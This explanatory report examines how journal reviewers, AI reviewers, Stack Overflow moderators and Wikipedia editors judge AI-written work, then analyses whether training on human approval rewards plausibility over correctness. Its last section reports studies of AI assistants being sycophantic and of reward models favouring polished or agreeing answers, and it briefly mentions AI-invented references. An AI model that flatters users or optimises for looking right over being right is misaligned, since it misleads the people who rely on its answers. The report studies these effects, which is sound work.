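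Reviewers who favoured complex writing in unassisted papers probably took complexity as a sign of expertise. Ease of reading, which swayed Reber and Schwarz's students, can't explain the reviewers' preference, because long sentences and long words are harder to read.

AI's effect on the number of papers is clearer. After authors began to use AI, they posted 36% more manuscripts on arXiv, which covers mainly physics, mathematics and computer science, 53% more on the biology site bioRxiv and 60% more on the social science site SSRN. If reviewers' time doesn't grow at the same rate, each paper will get less of it. Kusumegi and colleagues worry that editors will then rely more on the reputation of authors and their universities, which would undo some of the benefit that researchers who write in a second language have gained from AI.

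### Invented references and authors who can't explain their papers

Reviewers also miss errors that anyone could find with a search engine. GPTZero, an AI-detection company, scanned 4,841 of the 5,290 papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. Its software flagged references it couldn't trace, and its staff checked them and found 100 references to works that don't exist. These appeared in 53 papers, about 1% of those scanned. Three to five expert reviewers had assessed each paper.

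Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, sorted the 100 references by what was wrong with them. Sixty-six were entirely made up. Another 27 mixed real and false details, such as a list of authors who had worked together on a different paper. Four had a working identifier that led to a different article, so a reviewer who clicked on it would have seen a real paper and might not have checked further.

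Ansari argues that reviewers missed the references because each one combined several convincing features. That may explain the references with working links, but it can't explain the one whose author was "Firstname Lastname" and whose web address was still "to be updated". Anyone who read that entry would have noticed something wrong, so presumably no reviewer read it. The NeurIPS references are better evidence that reviewers skip the bibliography than that plausible text deceives them.

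An invented reference doesn't make a paper's main result wrong, and Ansari did not examine whether the 53 papers' results were right. The count also covers only accepted papers. NeurIPS received 21,575 submissions, and reviewers may have caught many invented references in the 16,000 or so that it didn't accept, so the share they missed is unknown. Ansari also cites an analysis of ICLR 2026 submissions that found more than 50 invented references, some in papers that reviewers rated 8 out of 10.

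Topaz, Roguin and colleagues (2026) audited 2.5 million biomedical papers for the Lancet. The share with at least one fabricated reference rose from about 4 in 10,000 in 2023 to about 57 in 10,000 in early 2026, according to 机器之心's *AI代写论文露馅？* (2026), a Chinese news report. Even at the later rate, more than 99% of papers had none. The rise is more likely due to authors submitting many more invented references, which reviewers still didn't check, than to reviewers becoming much more careless.

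The same news report describes an experiment at *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), a journal that judges papers by whether the evidence supports their claims. In August 2026 Nihar Shah, one of its editors-in-chief, picked ten submissions that the journal was about to reject without review and invited their authors to talk about them. One author withdrew the paper, one was too busy and one didn't turn up. Shah talked to authors about the other seven papers. Only one paper had an author who could answer all his questions. Three had authors who could explain the general idea but struggled with technical details. The last three each had a single author, who could not answer basic questions, such as what a symbol meant or where the paper supported a claim in its abstract.

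The author who answered everything had also made a major mistake in one of the paper's main conclusions, which Shah found and the author conceded. Understanding a paper doesn't guarantee that it's correct, and an author who understands nothing might still have submitted a correct AI-written result. But an author who can't follow the argument can't check it, so the reviewer may be the first person to look for errors.

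These interviews don't measure how many wrong papers pass review, because TMLR's editors had already decided to reject all ten. According to 机器之心, Shah picked the papers informally and partly wanted to test whether the journal was rejecting the right ones. The result supports the editors' judgment. They now reject about 53% of submissions without review, up from about 6% in 2023. Interviewing for eight papers took Shah 20 to 25 hours. TMLR has since made clarity a condition of acceptance, on the grounds that current AI writing is often roundabout and full of jargon. Complex prose of this kind used to be associated with published work.

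### How AI reviewers compare

In 2025, AAAI, a large AI conference, gave each of the 22,977 papers in the full review stage of its 2026 meeting one clearly labelled AI review alongside the human ones. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system produced all the AI reviews in less than a day, for under a dollar each. The system examined each paper in five stages: story, presentation, experiments, correctness and significance. It could run code to test the mathematics and search the web for earlier work. It then criticised and revised its own draft. The reviews contained no scores or recommendations.

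Authors and committee members returned 5,834 survey responses. On a scale from −2 to 2, they rated the AI reviews 0.67 points higher than the human ones for identifying technical errors, but also judged them more likely to contain technical errors of their own and to overemphasize minor issues. Among committee members, 47% agreed that the AI review had found problems a human would have struggled to catch, and 49% agreed that it had overlooked points a human would probably have caught. Only 14% said it had changed their view of the paper. Respondents chose whether to take part and knew which reviews were AI-written, so the survey measures their opinions of the reviews, not how many errors the reviews found.

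Planted errors give a more reliable measure. Ruslan Rust of the University of Southern California and colleagues tested 15 models on the papers that Schroter and colleagues' 607 reviewers had seen. They added clinical trials published in 2026, with the same 14 types of error, in case the models had memorised the answers. The models found between 53% and 99% of the errors, compared with about 27% for people (Гоменюк, 2026, *Большие языковые модели лучше людей обнаружили методологические ошибки в клинических исследованиях*). Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did best. Two other Anthropic models graded the reviews, which could have favoured it, but they used a fixed answer key and weren't told which model had written each review.

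AI reviewers did worse in other experiments. *Major Revision, Minor Accountability* (Hamroun, 2026) planted one methodological or statistical flaw in each of 200 articles published in 2026 by journals such as Nature, Science and Cell. Four current models found between 17% and 60.5% of the flaws. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026), the worst AI system caught 30 of 100 errors planted in ten psychology papers, and the best caught 71. Together the systems caught 93, because they tended to miss different errors. An editor might therefore gain more from adding a second AI reviewer than from replacing one model with a slightly better one.

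How a model is prompted also affects how many errors it finds. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, Alharbi (2026) tested two older, openly downloadable models on 165 ICLR submissions. The models found 12% of the verified errors when simply asked for a review, and 22% when one extra sentence told them to verify the paper. When they were given the papers' figures as well as the text, they found fewer errors and gave higher scores.

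| Study | Reviewers | Material | Share of errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Godlee | 221 people | One medical paper with eight weaknesses | 25% |
| Schroter and colleagues | BMJ reviewers | Three medical papers with nine major errors each | 29% to 33% |
| Alharbi | Two older AI models | 165 machine-learning submissions | 12% to 22% |
| Hamroun | Four AI models | 200 articles with one flaw each | 17% to 60.5% |
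| Litvak | AI models and commercial tools | Ten psychology papers with 100 errors | 30% to 71% |
| Rust and colleagues | 15 AI models | The BMJ papers and trials from 2026 | 53% to 99% |

Only the last row compares AI and people on the same errors. Differences between the other rows may come from which errors the researchers planted. One of the smallest errors in *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) was "affect" in place of "effect", while a biased trial can invalidate a whole paper. *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (Dycke and Gurevych, 2026) concentrated on broken research logic.

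A system can also achieve a high catch rate by objecting to everything. Litvak did not count false alarms, so the best system's 71 catches may have come with any number of unfounded objections. In Hamroun's study, the four models recommended major revision or rejection for 75.6% of the articles as published, although these had already passed review at demanding journals. Some published articles do deserve major revision, but the models disagreed too widely for all four to be right. One recommended major revision or rejection for 17.5% of the articles, and another did so for every article, so its recommendations don't distinguish stronger articles from weaker ones, even if some of its comments are useful.

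A model can also mention a problem in its review without giving it much weight in the score. *PaperAnchor* (2026) changed five numbers in the text of each of 60 papers so that they contradicted the rest of the text. More than nine in ten AI reviews quoted at least one of the wrong numbers, but the scores barely fell. *PaperAnchor* interprets the quotations as a sign that the models noticed the errors, but the models may sometimes have copied a wrong number into a summary without noticing that it was wrong. Either way, an editor who looked only at the score would learn almost nothing about the errors.

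### Why AI reviews can be better and still miss so much

*AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) contains the comparison most favourable to AI. It used 124 papers submitted to a Harvard service that pays outside experts well to comment on drafts before journal submission. The 134 human reviews were unusually good, and 88% of the authors who answered a survey rated theirs as high or very high quality. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the same papers, once with the experts' instructions and once with a specially written prompt and web access. GPT-5.5, a model from another company, compared the reviews without being told their source, and former journal editors judged a sample.

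The AI reviews did better on every criterion, with no fabricated sources and about a third the rate of incorrect claims. King and Worthington cite earlier comparisons with mixed results. Human reviewers of 119 articles in BMJ Open raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT, but two editors at a cardiology journal preferred AI reviews on five of seven criteria.

King and Worthington's result is compatible with Hamroun's, because the rate of incorrect claims measures how much of a review is wrong, while a planted flaw tests what the review leaves out. If three of the ten claims in a human review are wrong and one of the ten in an AI review is wrong, the AI review is more accurate, but both may have missed the flaw that ruins the paper. An AI reviewer can also outperform human reviewers while missing most major errors, as it would if they found about 30% and it found 45%.

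The two studies also differed in their tasks and models. The Harvard service tells its reviewers to help authors improve a draft, not to decide whether a journal should publish it, and a reviewer can give good advice without being good at making that decision. Hamroun's models had to make recommendations, and they disagreed most on those. King and Worthington ran a single leading model at its highest reasoning setting, whereas Hamroun used four models, two of which were openly downloadable.

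Ratings of reviews can also depend on whether the review looks right. An author who receives four pages of orderly criticism may be impressed before checking any of it, much as Steyvers and colleagues' participants trusted longer explanations more. King and Worthington acknowledge that AI judges can prefer text written by AI, so they tested for this by rewriting the human reviews in the AI's style. They also acknowledge that fluent but generic reviews can receive scores that are too high, so they checked the claims in each review against the manuscript.

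That check makes the figure for incorrect claims more informative than the overall win, because it tests claims against the manuscript instead of relying on anyone's impression of the review. It can't reveal an important error that neither reviewer mentioned. King and Worthington also did not measure whether authors who followed the AI's advice wrote better papers. A trial that planted errors in the drafts, then compared how many paid experts and current models caught and how many false alarms each raised, would give editors better evidence about which to rely on.

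### Errors that a manuscript doesn't reveal

Seven of Litvak's 100 errors were missed by every system. In all seven, Litvak had deleted information from the paper instead of inserting a mistake. A reviewer can spot a wrong number when it contradicts another one, but has to know that a missing number should be there to notice its absence. Advice to look for contradictions would not help reviewers find such omissions. In *PaperAnchor*, deleting five numbers lowered the scores slightly less than falsifying them did. Removing the experiments section and every table lowered a paper's score by about six points out of 100 with Claude Opus, 2.5 with the smaller Sonnet and not at all with Haiku, the smallest.

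Other errors lie in how the researchers did the work. Someone who tests a method on ten datasets and reports only the three where it did best can write the same paper as someone who tested it on just those three. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit by Luo and colleagues of two AI systems that do research on their own. The audit found selectively chosen tests, misused measures, results picked after the fact, and leaks of test data into training. Most of these problems could stay hidden in the finished manuscript.

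Luo and colleagues then found that an auditor detected problems with 53.7% accuracy from the manuscript alone and 81.5% accuracy when given the hidden working files as well. If half of the papers in the test had problems, these accuracies would correspond to a discrimination J of about 0.07 and 0.63, so the auditor with only the manuscript was close to guessing.

More expertise or a better model would do little to help a reviewer in that position, because the manuscript doesn't contain the evidence. Luo and colleagues built the test set themselves, so the figures don't show how common such problems are in ordinary papers. They suggest, however, that a journal worried about AI-run research would gain more by asking for the code, logs and failed experiments than by adding another reader of the manuscript. But reviewers, who are already short of time, would then have more to read.

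Liu and colleagues built a mathematical model of what this shortage might do. Let *x* be the share of authors who write mainly to get accepted, and *y* the share of reviews that rely on superficial signs of quality. Both groups gradually move towards whatever pays better:

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(α + βy)

dy/dt = ρy(1 − y)(γ + κx)

α is the advantage of writing mainly for acceptance when every review is careful, and β is how much that advantage grows as superficial reviewing spreads. γ is the advantage of superficial reviewing when no author writes mainly for acceptance, and κ is how much that advantage grows as papers written mainly for acceptance add to the workload. ρ sets how fast reviewers adapt relative to authors.

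Suppose α is −0.2 and β is 0.5. Writing for acceptance then benefits authors only when more than 40% of reviews are superficial. If reviewers face a similar threshold, the system has two stable outcomes. In one, careful reviews keep authors honest and the workload manageable. In the other, superficial reviews reward papers that look right, and authors submit so many of them that reviewers have no time to review carefully. No single reviewer or author can change the second outcome, because being careful only gives a reviewer more work and an author fewer publications.

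The feedback depends on κ being positive. If AI reduces the effort of checking papers faster than the effort of producing them, the extra workload disappears and the trap may never form. Liu and colleagues chose illustrative numbers and present the model as a warning, not a forecast, so it can't be used to predict which outcome real journals are heading for. It does imply that a temporary programme of audits and rewards for careful reviewers could have a lasting effect if it moved enough people across the threshold, while the effect of a smaller programme would fade when the money ran out.

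Authors are best placed to find hidden errors because they already have the working files. Tim Gehrunger of ETH Zurich writes in Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026) that many mathematicians now run their drafts through an AI model before posting them. Gehrunger also reports the results of AI searches for counterexamples in mathematics papers on arXiv. Of 656 papers from before August 2026, 5.95% had an error that would force the author to rework a central claim, compared with 1.46% of 137 papers from August and September.

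The second percentage represents only two papers, so the size of the fall is uncertain. But smaller errors also became less common, and the share of papers with no counterexample rose from 36% to 61%. The figures don't show which authors had used AI to check their work, and an AI search can also miss errors. Still, if authors are now removing mistakes before anyone else reads the paper, fewer errors could reach print even if reviewers continue to miss two thirds of those they are sent.

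## How online communities judge AI-written contributions

Many online communities publish contributions before anyone reviews them, unlike journals, which wait until reviewers have read a paper. A new answer on Stack Overflow or a new paragraph on Wikipedia appears at once and stays up unless a volunteer objects. No editor assigns anyone to read it, so a wrong contribution can stay up because readers believed it or because nobody read it closely.

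Question-and-answer sites also let members reward posts. On Stack Overflow, readers vote answers up or down, and the person who asked the question can mark one answer as accepted. Members also elect volunteer moderators, who can delete posts and suspend accounts. Voters and moderators can make different mistakes. Members might upvote fluent wrong answers that moderators later delete, while moderators might leave up wrong answers that nobody upvoted.

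### Why Stack Overflow banned AI answers

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and by 5 December Stack Overflow's moderators had banned members from writing posts with it. Stack Overflow's *Temporary policy* (2022) explains that ChatGPT's answers were often wrong, but that they "typically look like they might be good" and were very easy to produce. Many people posted them without the expertise or willingness to check them first. Thousands of answers arrived within days, and a volunteer often had to know the subject and read an answer in detail to see that it was bad.

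The moderators had been dealing with these answers themselves, so their account of their own workload is reliable. But they didn't publish a count of how many answers were wrong or how many votes the wrong ones had received. A member of the Python programming language's forum described the same problem in *Community policy on AI-generated answers (e.g. ChatGPT)* and wrote that ChatGPT imitates the form of a good answer "without necessarily having the substance". Such accounts come from people who noticed that something was wrong, so we can't tell from them how many wrong answers went unnoticed.

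The moderators called the ban temporary because the few who were on the site that weekend didn't think they had the right to impose a permanent rule. The ban is still in force. The 29 July version of Stack Overflow's *Policy* (2026) covers all generative AI and forbids members to use it to write or reword answers. The only exception is the text on a member's own profile. Moderators will probably delete an AI-written post along with any reputation points its author earned from it, and they may suspend repeat offenders, according to Stack Overflow's *What is this site’s policy on content generated by generative artificial intelligence*.

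Other sites in the same network have different rules. According to *UQ* (2025), the cryptography, history, physics and puzzle sites allow AI-written text if the poster credits it, while the mathematics and science fiction sites ban it.

### Votes and accepted answers

If members reward polish, AI-written answers should do well. Kim, Vitale and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production*, studied accepted answers on Stack Overflow in the year before and the year after ChatGPT's release. Members posted about 2.5 million answers over those two years. The researchers compared "consumers", who had mostly asked questions before the release, with "producers", who had mostly answered them. To look for signs of AI use, they had GPT-3.5 answer 54,575 randomly chosen questions and measured how closely members' answers resembled the model's.

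After the release, consumers' answers became more like GPT-3.5's, while producers' answers hardly changed. The share of consumers' answers that askers accepted fell immediately by about two percentage points and kept falling, while the share of producers' answers accepted rose by about two points. Kim and colleagues found that neither harder questions nor more competition from other answers explained the consumers' decline. They suggest that consumers' answers may have become less accurate, or that askers may have come to prefer established members.

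On this evidence, askers did not reward answers for sounding like ChatGPT. Askers can also judge answers better than most raters can, because they have the broken program and can try the suggested fix. But an answer can resemble GPT-3.5's without anyone having used AI, and Kim and colleagues didn't check which answers were right. About 4,500 consumers who had answered questions before the release stopped answering, and 611 others started, which may account for part of the fall. Moderators were also deleting suspected AI answers for much of the second year, so those that remained may not have been typical.

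Kim and colleagues could not study votes because the public data contain only running totals. *Unraveling the Impact* did study them, using a Reddit community for comparison, and found that Stack Overflow answers received more upvotes after the ban. If voters had been favouring AI answers, removing them should have lowered the average, so this result also counts against the idea that members reward the polish of AI text. But upvotes may have risen because people posted less after the ban and each remaining answer got more attention. Contributors may also have made more effort to signal their own knowledge, as participants did in a separate 440-person experiment when the rules restricted AI text, and voters may have liked that.

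Neither study sorted the answers into right and wrong, so it remains unknown whether voters favour wrong AI answers over right ones. The programmers in Kabir and colleagues' user study mostly preferred human answers, although they missed many of the errors in ChatGPT's answers.

### How volunteers fall behind

Stack Overflow's moderators complained above all about the workload, and a simple calculation shows how it could get out of hand. If *V* volunteers each spend *h* minutes a day on checking, and one answer takes *c* minutes to check, the number of answers they can check in a day is

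V × h / c

Suppose 50 volunteers each spend 30 minutes a day checking answers, and each answer takes 15 minutes to check. Together they can check 100 answers a day. Writing 100 answers by hand, at 30 minutes each, takes 3,000 minutes. Pasting the questions into a chatbot and posting its replies, at two minutes each, takes 200 minutes, so ten people doing this for 20 minutes a day can use up all the volunteers' time.

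If volunteers can check 100 answers a day and 150 are posted, the backlog grows by 50 a day. After a month, 1,500 answers are waiting, which would take the volunteers 15 days to clear even if nobody posted anything new.

The formula doesn't include the error rate, because volunteers have to read an answer to find out whether it is right. A more accurate model therefore doesn't shorten the queue, but it does reduce the harm done by answers that nobody reads. If the share of wrong answers falls from a half to a tenth, the 50 unread answers add five wrong answers a day to the site instead of 25.

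Volunteers can catch up by reading faster, but then they rely more on how right an answer looks. They can also judge an answer by who or what wrote it instead of checking whether it is right. The table shows how much time this could save the same 50 volunteers, again using illustrative times.

| What the volunteers decide | Minutes per decision | Answers dealt with per day |
|---|---|---|
| Whether an answer is right, after a full read | 15 | 100 |
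| Whether an answer is right, after a skim | 3 | 500 |
| Whether AI wrote the answer | 5 | 300 |
| Whether to suspend someone who posts 20 AI answers a day | 15 | 2,000 |

Stack Overflow's moderators reasoned similarly in 2022. They wrote that they had to deal with "users, rather than individual posts", and that they would punish people for posting ChatGPT's answers even if those "would otherwise be acceptable".

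A ban saves even more time if it stops people from posting AI answers, but they have to know about it. Moderators' records from 2023 indicated that many of the people they had warned or suspended did not know about the ban. Stack Exchange, the company that runs Stack Overflow and its sister sites, agreed that year to show a warning to people who paste text into the answer box.

### The strike over detecting AI text

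Rules against AI text work only if moderators can recognise it. On 29 May 2023, Stack Exchange told its moderators to stop acting on suspected AI posts in the vast majority of cases. The company reported that automatic detectors had "egregious false detection rates" on its sites (Stack Exchange, 2023). It also claimed that moderators' own judgments were often wrong and biased against non-native English speakers. Moderators disputed the company's claim that they had been relying on automatic detectors.

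On 5 June moderators and other members went on strike, arguing that the order would let false information and plagiarism spread. The two sides reached an agreement on 2 August that let moderators again remove a post if it showed one strong sign of AI use or several weaker ones. The list of signs is secret so that people can't use it to avoid detection.

Stack Overflow wanted any method of detecting AI-written posts, human or automatic, to mistakenly flag fewer than one in 50 human-written posts. Even at one in 50, the company expected about 150 mistaken suspensions over six months.

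Two members of the network then designed their own test, described in *Moderator run AI detection accuracy experiment results*. Thirty-three volunteers, 13 of them current or former moderators, judged whether posts on an imitation question-and-answer site were written by humans or AI in late 2023. They could use the clues that moderators normally have, such as the author's other posts and the time between question and answer. The human-written posts came from sites that had closed before language models could write convincing answers, and the AI-written ones came from three chatbots of the time. Under a scoring system that gave some partial credit, the volunteers were 92% accurate on human-written posts and 74% accurate on AI-written ones. Moderators did no better than other members.

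A reply to the results estimated the practical effect by counting only cases where a current moderator was confident that AI had written the post. Those moderators would have acted against about a third of the AI-written posts and 2.2% of the human-written ones, close to the company's limit.

Whether an error rate of 2.2% is acceptable depends on how common AI-written answers are. If 100 of 1,000 answers are AI-written, moderators remove 33 AI-written answers and about 20 human-written ones, so 38% of the removals are mistakes. If 500 are AI-written, they remove 165 AI-written answers and 11 human-written ones, so 6% of the removals are mistakes. Moderators who look only at answers that already seem suspicious are probably closer to the second case.

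The experiment included only one human-written answer that AI had reworded, and 19 of the 32 people who classified it thought it was purely human work. This suggests that Stack Overflow's ban on AI rewording is hard to enforce, although a single post is weak evidence. The organisers warn against drawing firm conclusions from any of their results, because the participants chose to take part and language models have changed greatly since 2023.

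Reddit moderators also have difficulty identifying AI-generated content. *There Has To Be a Lot That We're Missing* (2023) reports interviews with 15 of them. They generally thought that AI-generated content harmed their communities, and they relied on rules of thumb to find it because they had no dependable detectors. The interviews help explain how moderators work but can't establish how many AI posts they miss.

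In the Reddit community r/RealOrAI, people post pictures, videos and recordings for others to judge as real or AI-made. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May — For Now* (Elmas, 2026) analysed 285 posts whose submitters knew the answer and later revealed it. The community's overall verdict was right 72.3% of the time. It missed 24 of the 119 AI-made items (20%) and mistook 55 of the 166 real ones (33%) for AI.

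Over the year of the study, the odds that the community would mistake a real item for AI rose by about 16% a month. The odds that it would correctly identify an AI-made item rose at a similar rate, and overall accuracy did not change significantly. Members had apparently become more likely to answer "AI" without getting better at telling real items from AI-made ones.

Only 4% of the members' comments that gave reasons traced an item to its source. Far more relied on its appearance, such as odd hands or lighting. Summaries of the discussions mentioned sources more than four times as often as the comments did, so the better evidence tended to stand out once people had pooled their arguments.

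Elmas measured whether people can tell where an item came from, not whether they notice errors. These are different because an AI-made diagram can be accurate and a real photograph can have a false caption.

### Wikipedia and the problem of false citations

Wikipedia readers don't vote on individual edits, so the community's judgement shows mainly in what editors remove. Volunteers founded WikiProject AI Cleanup in 2023 to find and repair AI-written text. The project has a guide to recognising such text and a noticeboard for reporting it. A guideline adopted on 24 November 2025, which Willison (2025) quotes, said only that editors should not use language models to generate new articles "from scratch".

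On 20 March 2026, editors of the English Wikipedia extended the ban to text in existing articles. Adair's *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (2026) reports that more than 40 editors discussed the change and overwhelmingly supported it. Many had regarded the earlier guideline as a placeholder. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* quotes an explanation that reports about AI text had been increasing and that editors "were being overwhelmed". Like the Stack Overflow moderators' account, this is testimony about workload and does not measure how many false statements editors overlooked.

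Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models makes two exceptions. Editors may use AI to translate an article from another language's Wikipedia if they follow a separate set of rules. They may also use it to suggest refinements to their own writing, as long as they review the suggestions and the AI adds no content of its own. Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026) quotes a slightly later version that allows only "basic copyedits". Both versions warn that AI can change the meaning of a passage so that the cited sources no longer support it.

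A claim whose citation doesn't support it is harder to catch than one with no citation. Wikipedia editors expect a footnote after a factual claim, so someone who knows nothing about the subject can see within seconds that one is missing. A false citation supplies the expected footnote. If the source doesn't exist, a search may reveal the problem. Wiki Education, an organisation that trains new editors, describes in *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* how it spot-checks their work for invented sources.

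If a source cited on Wikipedia exists but doesn't support the claim, a search only confirms that the source is real. To catch the error, an editor has to get the book or article, find the right passage and compare it with the claim. That might take half an hour, while noticing a missing footnote might take ten seconds.

Litvak's AI reviewers had more trouble with missing information than with false information, but on Wikipedia missing citations are easy to notice because editors know where to expect them. Editors can't rely on missing citations to spot problems in AI-written text that has a footnote after every sentence.

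Wikipedia's page on large language models describes an "informal social contract" under which editors put significant effort into their contributions so that others don't have to clean up after them. The contract used to be partly self-enforcing, because someone who wanted to add three sourced paragraphs usually had to find the sources. AI lets a contributor skip that work and leave it to whoever checks the article.

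Experience also seems to matter. Kim and colleagues cite an interview study in which experienced Wikipedia editors used AI to explore and write about unfamiliar topics, while other editors rejected newcomers' AI-assisted edits that didn't follow the site's guidelines. Editors catch at least some bad AI text, although they can often spot a broken guideline more easily than a false statement.

### The correct work that authorship rules remove

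Moderators who enforce rules about who or what wrote a text also remove correct work. Suppose people post 300 AI-written answers and moderators detect a third of them, as in the volunteers' experiment. If half of the AI answers are wrong, which is close to the rate that Kabir and colleagues found for GPT-3.5, moderators delete 50 wrong answers and 50 right ones. If a newer model gets only one in ten wrong, they delete 10 wrong answers and 90 right ones.

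Stack Overflow still justifies its ban by saying that AI gives correct answers too rarely, but the 2026 version of its policy contains no new figures. In 2022 the moderators wrote that recognising a bad answer often took "at least some" expertise in the subject; the current wording is "significant" expertise. The change is consistent with wrong answers having become harder to recognise, but doesn't prove it. If they have become both harder to recognise and rarer, the case against the ban and the moderators' complaint about checking answers are both stronger.

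Some of the site's other reasons don't depend on how often AI is wrong, so they apply to correct answers too. According to DevClass' *Stack Exchange dabbles with AI answers*, Stack Overflow also says on its help page that people expect answers from humans, and that anyone who wanted an AI answer could easily have got one elsewhere. These reasons are hard to reconcile with the company's own experiments with AI answers, which DevClass also describes.

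A ban can also discourage people from joining. *Unraveling the Impact* found fewer first-time contributors after Stack Overflow introduced its ban. That is a real loss for a site where monthly questions have fallen by nearly 76% since ChatGPT's launch, according to The News International's *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (2026).

Programmers had a similar argument in October 2026, when r/opensource, Reddit's largest community for open-source software, restricted AI-generated projects. Smith (2026), in *Reddit’s r/opensource AI Ban Targets the Wrong Problem*, objects that the restrictions could shut out legitimate developers, and would prefer communities to enforce code quality and hold contributors accountable without banning AI tools. This would keep good AI-assisted work, but someone would still have to spend time judging the code or questioning its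 author. Nihar Shah's interviews with authors at *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* took 20 to 25 hours for eight papers.

Most large platforms are less strict than Stack Overflow. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (Gao, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) examined 40 social media platforms in 2025 and found that just over two thirds had explicit rules about AI content. Most of these platforms apply their existing content rules to it and deal with disclosure, for example through labels. Labelling, like the requirement on some Stack Exchange sites to credit AI, leaves correct work in place and warns readers to be careful. But where labelling depends on posters' honesty, the people who never check their AI answers may also be the least likely to label them.

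Wikipedia's guideline bans AI-written article text but acknowledges that some people naturally write like a chatbot, so editors need more evidence than suspicious style before they can punish anyone. It advises them to consider whether the text follows Wikipedia's content policies and what else the person has recently edited. This protects innocent writers, but editors may still have to check the sources, which they don't have time to do.

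## Does training on human approval reward looking right?

Critics of preference-based training worry that it makes models better at looking right without making them right more often. Their argument has four steps:

1. Evaluators approve answers partly because the answers look right.
2. A reward model trained on those approvals gives points for plausibility as well as correctness.
3. Training steers the language model towards high-scoring answers, including some that score highly only because they look right.
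4. The answers become more convincing without becoming more correct.

Experiments with human raters support the claim that approval depends partly on plausibility. For example, Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers overlooked more errors in answers that sounded authoritative. But this doesn't necessarily mean that training on approval rewards looking right over being right. A reward model might learn mostly from raters' correct judgments, and a model trained to please people who like both polish and correctness might improve at both.

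### What reward models learn from raters

Developers usually fit a reward model to raters' choices with a formula called the Bradley–Terry model. Each answer gets a score r, and the gap between two scores predicts how often raters will prefer one answer to the other:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

Suppose raters choose the more polished of two equally correct answers 73% of the time, but the correct one of two equally polished answers only 52.5% of the time. A reward model that fits these choices perfectly will give an answer one extra point for being more polished and 0.1 points for being correct.

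The best-documented case is AI agreeing with the user. Anthropic's *Towards understanding sycophancy in language models* (2023) reports that five leading AI assistants were sycophantic across four kinds of writing task, and examines human preference data for a cause. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) says the 2023 study found that raters tended to prefer responses matching the user's beliefs, even after allowing for truthfulness and other qualities.

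Shapira and colleagues then tested whether reward models share this preference. They took factual questions, added a user's mistaken belief to each, and for each one generated 64 responses that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. Publicly available reward models gave the endorsements a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. On the rest they generally scored the corrections higher, so they did reward truth, but not reliably. The responses came from a model told to agree or disagree, and the percentages might differ for responses given without that instruction.

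Reward models can also give higher scores for surface features that raters showed no preference for. Wu, whose crowdworkers rarely noticed that their choices had been swapped, also trained reward models on a public set of human preferences after randomly reversing some of the labels. With half of the labels reversed, the data contained no information about what people liked, but the models' scores still tended to rise with the length of the response. The correlation was 0.39, compared with 0.16 for reward models trained on the original labels.

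Wu then used the reward models for "best-of-N" selection, in which a language model writes several answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. When half of the training labels were reversed, picking from up to 64 answers was no better than picking at random, as judged by a reward model trained on the original labels. The selecting model's score for the chosen answer still rose with the number of answers. This was bound to happen, because adding answers can't lower the highest score, whatever the scores measure. A developer who watched only that score would think the answers were improving.

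Reversing half of the labels is an extreme case. Reversing fewer did less damage but was hard to detect. With 10% reversed, the reward model's accuracy in predicting human choices fell by only 0.9 percentage points. Wu judged the selected answers with another reward model trained on human preferences, so the experiment measures how well the answers matched raters' tastes, not whether they were correct.

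Random mistakes by raters partly cancel out in a large dataset, but shared biases don't. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found in *Position* that raters who answered inconsistently also leaned in a particular direction. Removing the most inconsistent raters from one dataset changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Harm is partly a matter of values, and the researchers expect ratings to be more dependable when one answer is clearly better than the other.

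### When a biased reward makes answers less correct

During training, developers normally penalise a model for moving too far from its starting point. In the ideal case, training under this penalty multiplies the probability of each answer y by e^(λr(y)), where λ is the strength of the training:

π_λ(y) = π₀(y) × e^(λr(y)) / Z

Here π₀(y) is the answer's probability before training, and Z rescales the results so that they add up to one. A small increase in λ changes an answer's probability by an amount proportional to π_λ(y) × (r(y) − E[r]), where E[r] is the current average reward. Answers with above-average rewards become more likely, and those with below-average rewards become less likely.

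Let c(y) be 1 if an answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, so that its average E[c] is the share of right answers. Multiplying each change in probability by c(y) and adding up over all answers gives

dE[c]/dλ = E[c × r] − E[c] × E[r] = Cov(c, r)

The share of right answers therefore rises when correctness and reward have a positive covariance, and falls when the covariance is negative. If q is the current share of right answers, the covariance equals

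q(1 − q) × (average reward of right answers − average reward of wrong answers)

Correctness improves, at least at first, if right answers score higher on average than wrong ones.

Suppose the reward is 1 point for polish plus 0.1 for correctness, as with the raters above, and λ is 2. Suppose also that half of the answers are right before training, and that 40% of the right answers and 60% of the wrong ones are polished. Right answers then score 0.5 on average and wrong ones 0.6. Training lowers the share of right answers from 50% to 47% and raises the share of polished answers from 50% to 88%. The table compares this with cases in which polish is equally common among right and wrong answers, or more common among right ones.

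| Polished before training: right answers | Polished before training: wrong answers | Right answers after training | All answers that are polished after training | Wrong answers that are polished after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 60% | 47% | 88% | 92% |
| 50% | 50% | 55% | 88% | 88% |
| 60% | 40% | 62% | 88% | 83% |

The raters have the same strong bias in every row, but the model becomes less accurate only in the top one. Rater bias therefore reduces accuracy only if the feature raters like is also more common in wrong answers, by enough to outweigh the credit they give for being right. This can happen, as when Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers distrusted cautious answers that contained fewer errors.

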